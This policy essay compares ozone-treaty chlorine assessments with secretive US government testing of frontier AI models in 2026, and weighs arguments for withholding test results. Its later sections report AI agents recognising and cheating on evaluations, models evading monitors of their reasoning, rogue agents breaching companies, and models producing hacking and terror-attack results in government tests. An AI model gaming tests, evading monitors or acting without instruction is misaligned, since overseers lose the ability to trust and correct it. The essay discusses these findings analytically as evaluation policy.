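| Panel reports, 1998 | Beijing, 1999 | Add bromochloromethane; limit HCFC production |
| Panel reports, 2006 | Montreal, 2007 | Bring forward the main HCFC phase-out by ten years, to 2020, and to 2030 in developing countries |
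| Panel reports, 2014 | Kigali, 2016 | Add HFCs, to fall by 80 to 85 per cent by the 2040s |

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are CFC substitutes that break down sooner and do less harm to ozone. Methyl chloroform, also called 1,1,1-trichloroethane, is an industrial solvent.

Assessors did not always know what governments would do with their work. A table that NOAA published with the 1994 assessment lists a "Vienna Amendment (?)" for 1995, but the parties made only adjustments in Vienna that year, not an amendment.

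### Chlorine under different phase-out dates

The 1989 scientific assessment for the London meeting showed how much chlorine the atmosphere would contain in 2060 under different controls. At the time of the assessment, the atmosphere contained about 3 parts per billion of chlorine. The Antarctic ozone hole had first appeared when the level was between 1.5 and 2.

| Controls | Chlorine in 2060 (parts per billion) |
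|---|---|
| Freeze CFCs and halons at 1985 levels | 9.2 |
| Halve them by 2000, with HCFCs replacing part of the cut | 7.2 |
| Cut them by 95 per cent by 2000, with HCFCs replacing part of the cut | 5.4 |
| Cut them by 95 per cent, hold carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform at their 1985 levels in the air, and do not replace CFCs with HCFCs | 3.6 |
| End all of these and the main HCFC by 2000 | 1.9 |

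The 1987 treaty's controls were similar to those in the second row, so chlorine would more than double even if every country complied. The third row shows that almost eliminating the listed substances would still not be enough, partly because carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform were not yet listed. WMO described a complete phase-out of CFCs, halons and those two chemicals as one of the few ways to restore the ozone layer over Antarctica.

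After London, governments wanted to know what they would gain by moving faster still. Prather, Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Future Chlorine-Bromine Loading and Ozone Depletion*, a chapter of the 1991 scientific assessment, calculated future concentrations by treating the lower atmosphere as one well-mixed box. For each gas the calculation amounts to

dC/dt = E/k − C/τ

where C is the concentration in parts per trillion, E is the quantity emitted each year, k is the quantity needed to raise the concentration by one part per trillion, and τ is the average time the gas lasts. The world emitted 360 kilotonnes of CFC-11 in 1985, and 23.2 kilotonnes raise the concentration by one part per trillion, so a year's emissions added 15.5 parts per trillion. Each molecule carries three chlorine atoms. Three more years at that rate would therefore add about 0.14 parts per billion of chlorine, before any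 losses. CFC-11 lasts 55 years on average, so about 40 per cent of what factories released in 2000 would still be in the air in 2050.

In UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991), the panel chairs gave the parties a table of similar calculations. Each row shows a different set of controls, and the last column adds up each year's chlorine excess over the 1985 level of 3 parts per billion.

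| Controls | Peak (parts per billion) | Back to 3 | Back to 2 | Total excess (parts per billion × years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London schedule | 4.12 | 2037 | 2066 | 31.4 |
| CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and halons three years earlier | 3.92 | 2031 | 2059 | 20.7 |
| Methyl chloroform ended by 1996 | 4.07 | 2037 | 2065 | 28.8 |
| Both of these changes | 3.87 | 2031 | 2059 | 18.1 |
| Both changes, and less use of HCFCs | 3.87 | 2018 | 2052 | 14.9 |
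| The same, with five years' grace for developing countries instead of ten | 3.87 | 2016 | 2050 | 13.8 |

Moving the CFC phase-out from 2000 to 1997 lowers the peak by only 0.20 parts per billion, but it cuts the total excess by a third. The chairs estimated that, at middle latitudes, each 0.1 parts per billion above 3 removes a further 0.5 per cent of summer ozone and 0.75 per cent of winter ozone. The earlier date therefore prevents a 1 per cent loss of summer ozone at the peak. Over the whole period, the benefit is equivalent to keeping summer ozone 1 per cent higher for more than 50 years. The environmental effects panel had estimated that, if nothing else changed, a 1 per cent loss of ozone would lead to cataracts blinding 100,000 to 150,000 more people worldwide.

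According to the synthesis, phasing out CFCs in 1997 could cost several billion dollars more than doing so in 2000, mainly because owners would have to scrap or convert refrigerators and air conditioners early. An even earlier phase-out would cost disproportionately more. The chairs said they lacked the data for a detailed comparison of costs and benefits, but concluded that the case for stricter controls was stronger than in 1989.

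The exact years in the table are not very reliable. Prather and colleagues made different assumptions about substitutes and developing countries, and calculated that chlorine would return to 3 parts per billion in 2027 under the London schedule, ten years sooner than in the synthesis. But they found that the three-year acceleration would cut the total excess by 33 per cent, close to the synthesis's 34 per cent. In their calculations, even stopping all emissions of these chemicals worldwide in 1993 lowered peak chlorine by only 0.21 parts per billion, because most of the chlorine was already in the air or on its way.

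In Copenhagen the parties set the same end dates as the scenarios for methyl chloroform (1996) and HCFCs (2030), and an end date for CFCs one year earlier than in the scenarios. They did not change the ten-year grace period. But the two largest producers had already decided when to stop producing CFCs before the parties' working group first discussed the synthesis in April 1992. In February NASA reported very high levels of reactive chlorine over the northern hemisphere, and within days President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would end production by the end of 1995. The European Community adopted the same date in March.

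According to the *Executive Summary* of a later assessment, chlorine in the lower atmosphere peaked at 3.7 parts per billion, somewhat below every scenario in the synthesis. By 2008 it was falling only two-thirds as fast as scientists had forecast, because developing countries, particularly in East Asia, were producing more HCFCs, and old equipment and foam were still leaking CFCs.

### How much the assessments mattered

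The organisations behind the assessments give them much of the credit for the controls. WMO calls its assessments the basis for the negotiations of 1985 and 1987, and NOAA's *Executive Summary* of the 1998 edition describes the earlier ones as input to the treaty's amendments and adjustments. But the timing of these decisions is weak evidence that the assessments led to them. The panels report at least every four years, so almost any decision will follow an assessment, whatever its cause.

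Political scientists who also think expert knowledge mattered disagree about how. Peter Haas, in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), credits an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works, what counts as evidence and what governments should do about it. He includes atmospheric scientists and officials at UNEP and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in this network, and argues that governments acted soonest where its members had influence. His account helps explain why the United States acted before most of Western Europe, but it explains less well why many of the scientists avoided recommending policy.

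In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives more weight to the official assessments than to the experts as a group. He points out that research on CFCs had been public for years without producing an agreement, because each side could cite the results it preferred. The 1985 assessment established some claims that no side could credibly deny any longer, above all that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses. Parson also stresses the technology panels, on which engineers from companies that used CFCs worked out how to do without the chemicals and spread the solutions through their industries.

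In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Karen Litfin describes how officials, especially at the EPA, acted as "knowledge brokers" and presented the problem in terms of how much chlorine the atmosphere would contain. Because CFCs last for decades, this approach favoured early cuts even when models predicted modest ozone losses. She also argues that the Antarctic hole influenced negotiators who had formally agreed to leave it out of the discussion. The chlorine tables fit her account, but there was also a good scientific reason to focus on chlorine. Scientists could calculate it fairly reliably from emissions and lifetimes, while the ozone models of 1989 still lacked the reactions that had caused the Antarctic hole.

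Other explanations give assessments a much smaller role. One is that the large chemical companies switched to supporting controls because they expected to profit from the substitutes. US producers and users had endorsed international limits in 1986, a year before the treaty, and a worldwide ban would open a market for newer, more expensive chemicals that few of their competitors could make. Fifteen CFC producers paid for a study of possible substitutes, and the 1989 scientific assessment drew on it. In 1991 the technology panel found that world CFC consumption was already 40 per cent below its 1986 level. By that account, governments in Copenhagen were largely confirming what industry was already doing.

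Another explanation is that the United States wanted a treaty and had the power to get one. It had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and its companies wanted foreign rivals to face similar rules. Members of Congress threatened to restrict imports from countries that did not act. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), argues that the decisive factor was a cost-benefit analysis in which the United States gained far more than it paid, even if no other country joined, chiefly because fewer people would die from skin cancer. Officials needed scientific estimates of ozone loss to produce that analysis.

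The assessments are a poor explanation for why governments acted at all in 1987. The Academy's latest estimate was the lowest it had ever published, the international assessment's ranges were too wide to imply any particular limit, and the cause of the Antarctic hole was unknown. US pressure, companies' interests and alarm about the hole probably explain more of the decision.

The assessments explain the later tightening better than industry's interests do. Du Pont's commercial interest in substitutes was much the same on 4 March 1988 as on 24 March, and the main thing that changed in between was the Trends Panel's announcement. One of the company's own scientists, Mack McFarland, had served on the panel, so managers did not have to take its findings from outsiders. Industry's interests also do little to explain the additions to the treaty in 1990. Methyl chloroform had thousands of small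 users who gained nothing from losing a cheap solvent, and governments listed it after the assessment had shown how much chlorine the solvent would contribute.

The treaty was partly responsible for industry's progress by 1991. Birmpili, writing as head of the Ozone Secretariat, says that substitutes in the 1980s either did not exist or seemed too costly, and that the Protocol gave companies the signal to invest in them. Once they had invested, the technology panel could report that an earlier date was feasible, and governments could adopt it at a lower cost than expected in 1987.

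An assessment alone has not been enough, however. The panels reported again in 2002, but the parties made no major change to the phase-out schedules between 1999 and 2007. When they brought forward the end of HCFCs in 2007, they also had a climate reason to act. HCFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and a study published that spring had shown that the Protocol was already limiting warming more than the first round of cuts under the Kyoto climate treaty.

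## Classified testing of AI models in the United States

### CAISI's tests before June 2026

The US government has tested frontier models since 2024, but it has published nothing that other governments could use the way ozone negotiators used the chlorine tables. The work began at the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in the Commerce Department. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their new models. Later that year it published two reports, written with its British counterpart, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports described the tests, which included biology and hacking, and gave each model's scores.

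Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 brought the number of participating developers to five. Participation is voluntary. NIST announced at the same time that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

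Under the agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its release. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they send feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. Its founding members in 2024 included the Energy Department and its national laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The taskforce gives CAISI access to knowledge it lacks. For example, it often takes a weapons chemist rather than a computer scientist to tell whether a model's answer would really help someone make a nerve agent.

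The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, meaning secure facilities and computers where evaluators can use secret material. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went slightly further, reporting that the models would be tested there. Some of CAISI's results could have become secret through derivative classification even before the June order.

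CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST's list of the centre's announcements includes only a handful of published evaluations, and those published since the centre changed its name seem to deal only with Chinese models, most recently DeepSeek V4 Pro. Outsiders were therefore learning little from CAISI about unreleased American models even before anyone told it to stop publishing.

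### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave the leading role to other agencies. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) put the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, in charge of a new testing system and gave them 60 days to design it. They had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but CAISI appears nowhere in the text. The system works in five steps:

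1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and use it to set the threshold for a covered frontier model.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the defence department.
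4. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
5. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order does not define advanced cyber capabilities. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, the definition is apparently meant to emerge from the classified process itself. This leaves the agencies a lot of discretion, because the choice of test can determine which models count as advanced. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores for three American models on two public benchmarks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult hacking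 puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench (per cent) | CTF-Archive (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |

If the threshold were 50 per cent, it would cover only Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive. The NSA may use neither benchmark, or combine dozens of them, and a developer has to ask to find out whether its next model will qualify.

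Once a developer has asked, it has little leverage. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the agencies decide what to share and with whom. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the order sets no deadline for an answer and that a developer has limited means of challenging a designation based on a classified record. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. Another law firm, Skadden, advises developers to consider security clearances for their staff (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). Clearances will be easier for Google to arrange than for a start-up.

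The NSA helps to set the standard and its director then decides which models meet it, which is a weakness in the design. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the system is in a position to catch errors, and proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations independently. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers, but they depend on the defence department for contracts, so they would find it harder to contradict the NSA than to contradict OpenAI.

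In the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", a phrase that seems to count the government as a trusted partner too. Press reports often describe the 30 days instead as a period before public release. Levi and colleagues read the order as giving the government access to the model first, the partners next and everyone else later. The order does not say how long the partners' stage lasts. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days.

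The government's access is subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements, which protect the developer. These requirements are separate from classification and could prevent an official from publishing a test result even if its release would not damage national security.

The trusted partners are meant to use the models to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers get similar tools. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that might gain access to covered models. But it sets no criteria for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria because companies currently cannot tell why they were accepted or turned down.

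Section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new AI models, so a developer can refuse to take part and release its model anyway. According to WSGR Data Advisor, this protection does not extend to export controls, and a model designated for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for them. The Biden administration had also used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to demand information from developers. Levi and colleagues add that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts. If any of this happens, the secret threshold could have consequences that developers did not agree to, even though the scheme is voluntary.

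### A benchmark limited to cyber capabilities

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but was mediocre at finding software flaws, would fall outside the framework. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks in general, and its report on GLM-5.2 includes a test of how readily models answer sensitive questions about biology. CAISI may well be running similar tests on unreleased American models, but the order does not attach any threshold or period of access to the results.

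The benchmark also measures what a model can do, rather than what it will do without being told. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that the White House completed the framework weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision. A high hacking score would have shown that such agents could break into a company's systems, but evaluators would have needed other tests to learn whether they were likely to try.

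Hacking is a practical place to begin. It was the immediate concern in June, and a computer can check automatically whether an attack has worked, while checking a biological protocol may require a laboratory and several months. The parties to the Montreal Protocol also began with a short list of chemicals, but they lengthened it through public amendments, whereas the president would decide whether to extend the June order to biology.

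### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies.

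The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also described a dispute within the administration. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The White House and CAISI did not immediately answer Gizmodo's questions, so the exact terms of the instruction are unclear, including whether it covered all models or only American ones.

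CAISI's next publications suggest that the pause was partial. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, is dated 8 July but cites a stock-market value from 17 July, so CAISI must have published or revised it after that. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model, and updated it on 12 August.

Both reports include American models for comparison, with some of their safeguards switched off. In the joint assessment, the most capable models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 cases. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, the best American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps. The US government measured these hacking results for American models, and they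 were published after the reported halt. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that such scores are too dangerous to release.

CAISI still issues guidance, but it seems to have published no assessment of a model since August. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, slightly too broadly, that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The centre's guidance includes ten practices for handling AI agents that go out of control, which it published with the NSA and CISA in October. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises this guidance, which defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. Companies can use the definition to classify their own incidents,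 but they can't learn from the guidance how often CAISI has seen one.

NIST has started a separate testing platform called AITE. According to Defense One (2026), outside organisations supply original, non-public datasets, each with a suitable task, and developers submit models for testing on them. Keeping the data private stops developers from training a model on the answers. NIST planned the first evaluations for August 2026. The platform could provide independent results on American models if NIST publishes the findings.

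### The voluntary framework

The agencies' deadline was 1 August, and on 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete but did not release the document. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House also declined to disclose the testing metrics or when companies would begin to use the framework.

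According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but withheld. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models the government wants to test, reviewed a draft and so had a chance to comment on the rules, but independent researchers do not know what the rules are.

The order outlines the framework's contents, requiring it to cover requests for a designation, the government's access and the choice of partners. The outline omits most of what a developer or a critic would want to know, including how long the NSA may take to decide, who handles the model during the 30 days, and what the government will do if it finds something alarming and the developer still wants to release the model.

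The document was still unpublished in September, and there is no sign that the White House had released it by December. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or disclose whether they had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process had been "productive". He may be right, but a company that had a bad experience would not have to disclose it.

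### What outsiders can see

The table applies the five parts that officials can open or close to the two testing arrangements.

| Part | Process under the June order | CAISI's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Not public | Test records mostly unpublished; some American models' scores appear in reports on Chinese models |
| Method | Classified | Described in the published reports, which use both public and private benchmarks; otherwise undisclosed |
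| Finding | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate"; nobody has to publish it | More than 40 evaluations completed by May 2026, few of them published |
| Threshold for action | Classified | None announced |
| Participants | Responsible agencies named in the order; OpenAI says it submitted Astra; no public list of covered models or trusted partners | Five developers known; most of the models tested are not |

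The biggest difference from the ozone system is that the finding and the threshold are public there but not in the US system. An outsider who learned that a model had crossed the US threshold would still not know how capable the model was.

### Changes between September and December 2026

On 29 September the president ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) concludes that the order changes very little for now, because it does not amend statutes or place duties on companies. CAISI was renamed CAISSI as a result. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is still industry's main point of contact for testing.

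The same day, six technology companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, agreeing to voluntary internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this light approach, which the president called "self-policing", with the government scrutiny he ordered in June. The accord does not replace the June order, but it makes the purpose of government testing less clear. If companies hire their own evaluators, they may treat a classified test more as a courtesy to the government than as a check on themselves.

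In October the president created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate policy. Under its charter, the force has 120 days to write a report on AI risks, civil liberties and standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It must also consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The report will go to the president and his chief of staff, who might not publish it.

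Clayton's appointment brought AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees it as part of an effort to treat model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, to the detriment of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights (Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*).

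CAISSI is in a weak position. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has had no permanent director since the second of this year's two directors resigned. AP's November story cited two unnamed former officials who said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

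Other public bodies have continued to publish tests of American models. In November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress and does not answer to the White House, released the results of covert tests on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Its staff had posed as ordinary users that spring and asked for help with terrorist attacks. All four models supplied usable information, and outside experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attacks on the power grid would have an effect. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO withheld its prompts and the attack instructions, and did not say which model had produced which plan. GAO tested each model only once, so the results cannot show which company's safeguards are weakest. The release is evidence that a government body can publish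 an alarming finding without revealing the dangerous details.

In December UK AISI published hacking results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards switched off. Both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports a caution from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the simulation does not prove the models could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or go unnoticed by a capable security team. The British results are public, but the NSA does not appear to have announced whether Astra is a covered frontier model.

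## Reasons for withholding AI test results

The British and US governments both worry about hackers, but only Britain seems to have published results of hacking tests on OpenAI's Astra models, so that worry cannot be the whole reason for American secrecy. There are at least five arguments for withholding test results. They rest on different premises, and most of them justify keeping only some parts of a test secret.

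### Details that help attackers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes many kinds of information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011), three of which could apply to an AI test. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the log of a test in which an AI successfully attacked widely used software. A general idea can be hazardous even without details, because proof that something is possible encourages others to attempt it. Drawing attention to a known method can also be hazardous, because it spares an attacker from having to work out which of many options is best.

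Withholding information reduces the danger of misuse only if attackers cannot get it some other way, can use it, and would gain more from it than defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares several fields on these points. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates spread it. Publishing how to make a biological virus is riskier, because there may be no vaccine, as is still the case for HIV. Publishing a centrifuge blueprint favors attackers even more clearly, because it does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

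Shevlane and Dafoe think AI has less in common with software flaws than many AI researchers assume. When criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which can't be patched like software. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases.

This argument justifies withholding evidence such as attack logs and working code, and any part of the method that could serve as instructions. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the finding. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research that helps people build or use a technology, which a success rate does not do. Bostrom's point about attention could apply to a success rate, but by the end of 2026 hackers already knew that AI models could help them. The argument also fits US policy badly, because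 the classified benchmark covers hacking, where publication often favours defenders, and leaves out biology, where the case for secrecy is stronger.

How dangerous a log is also depends on the target. If a model breaks into a network that evaluators invented, readers may learn a technique from the log, but it exposes no real victim. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes tests on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, compared with 14 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these successes may depend on unrepaired flaws, so the logs would be valuable to a criminal, but the percentages would be of little use.

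### Tests that stop working once they are known

If a test's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering them. The argument for secrecy depends on two assumptions, that a leak would make the scores unreliable and that evaluators cannot easily write a replacement test. Hugh Zhang and colleagues checked the first in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote about a thousand new problems to match a popular public benchmark, and some models were up to 8 per cent less accurate on them. The most capable models showed little sign of having memorised the old problems.

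Evaluators can justify hiding a test's questions and answers, which are part of the method, but they have no reason to hide the scores. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents a benchmark of 2,500 public expert-level questions and keeps a further set private to check whether a model has memorised the public ones.

The best objection to keeping test questions private is that outsiders cannot correct them. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research conflicted with about 29 per cent of the official answers to the public chemistry and biology questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a check it could not have done on the private set.

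Outsiders also need to know who funded a test and who has seen its hidden questions, even when there is good reason to keep the questions secret. The research institute Epoch AI launched a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024 and kept most of the problems from the public. Some weeks later it disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work, and then that the company had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but anyone comparing its scores with a rival's would have wanted to know about the arrangement.

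Someone might extend the argument for secrecy to the threshold, because a developer that knows the limit could train a model to score just below it. In the comparable case of Volkswagen's diesel cars, the emission limits were public, but the company could cheat because the test was predictable and the cars' software could recognise it. Regulators have since added road tests and kept the limits public.

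AI models can sometimes recognise tests too, which strengthens the case for keeping test scenarios secret. AISI reported in April 2026 that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Publishing a scenario would give future models more to recognise, but even if it stays secret, a model may notice that its surroundings look artificial.

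Secrecy may also protect a test only briefly. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated network that the Astra models broke into, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Once every new model passes a test, evaluators have little reason to keep the questions secret.

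### Intelligence sources and national capabilities

An intelligence agency may build a test from secret information. If the NSA copied a foreign government's defences into a simulated network, or included one of its own attack techniques, detailed results could show an adversary what the NSA knows. Even a score on an ordinary test might reveal how far ahead American models are, or which one is most worth stealing. Bostrom calls this an enemy hazard, in which information makes an opponent stronger and so more dangerous.

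A column in Semafor similarly argues that the US framework's real use is to give the government a head start, which could be valuable for attack as well as defence and which a government would want to keep private. The columnist concedes that secrecy does not inspire confidence, and points out that there are no secret tests for car safety.

If its premises hold, this argument can justify keeping every part of a test secret, including the names of the intelligence staff who ran it. The threshold could also be sensitive if officials based it on what the NSA's own hackers can do. But officials could use an argument this broad to hide almost anything, and outsiders could not tell whether it really applied. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He cites Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, and that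 openness, at least in peacetime, makes a country militarily stronger.

A more specific objection is that most of the models are commercial products, so a foreign government can test them once they are on sale, although the safeguards will hinder its tests. UK AISI's published scores, from tests with some or all of those safeguards off, already show roughly what the leading American models can do. The NSA may still need to protect the secret knowledge behind its tests, but that does not require withholding every result.

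### Confidentiality in exchange for information

Developers know things about their models that a government could learn only slowly or not at all, such as how the models were trained and what went wrong in internal tests. Participation in US testing is voluntary, and a company that expects its worst results to be published may stop submitting models. This is a reason for secrecy only if publication would hurt the company and the government has no other way to get the information. It justifies withholding any trade secrets in the evidence or test method, and the identity of a model the company has not yet announced. Companies may also want to withhold unfavourable findings, although the public most needs to know about these.

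Developers' own publications suggest that they can tolerate a fair amount of bad publicity. A developer usually describes a new model's test results and safeguards in a document called a system card. The public change log for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company revised the card six days after publication. The revision clarified which tests of the model's behaviour OpenAI had designed after training, and added that observing no failures does not prove the model is reliable in every setting. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning. This finding was based largely on tests in which evaluators told the models to try.

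OpenAI also explained publicly why it had given Astra its highest risk rating for hacking. For example, the model had built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file. This description shows how serious the result was without giving the steps. Still, OpenAI chose what to measure and what to publish, and readers of a system card cannot tell which results the company left out.

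The strongest objection is that a government can require companies to report, so it need not offer secrecy in return. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify any redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

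Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, as well as reports of serious safety incidents. Both are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents, so readers should be able to learn what kinds are happening but not which company was responsible.

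The European Union relies more on confidential reports. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI send the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each model that might pose risks to society as a whole. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce those risks, and they may leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards, so a company could follow the code without telling the public much.

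Forcing companies to disclose information also has limits, because a company can answer every question on a form and volunteer nothing else, and a regulator with few technical staff might not notice the omissions. Promising confidentiality is probably still worthwhile for details that a company would otherwise never write down, but it is harder to defend for a finding that a model already on sale is dangerous.

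### Time to repair software

The June 2026 order offers trusted partners early access so that they can repair flaws first. Security researchers already do something similar, usually telling the software's maker about a flaw before they publish the details, often 90 days later. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI was notifying software maintainers about two previously unknown flaws that Astra had discovered and used in an internal test. The case for keeping such details secret is strong until a patch exists.

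But this justifies withholding only the evidence, and only for a limited time. Publishing the finding can speed up repairs, because organisations that are not trusted partners may otherwise not know they need to hurry. After the Zero Energy test, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued a public warning, summarised in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). He advised organisations to patch flaws within hours rather than days, and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

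Haigh also said that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading models by four to six months, and that some would probably match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. If a government kept its finding secret for that long, most defenders would lose their time to prepare.

### What UK AISI published

UK AISI's reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra show how much a government can publish about a model's hacking abilities without giving readers usable attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives a success rate of 73 per cent on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. In a 32-step simulated network attack, Mythos Preview completed every step in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. It did not complete a second simulation, which focused on industrial control systems. UK AISI cautioned that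 the simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would defeat a well-defended system.

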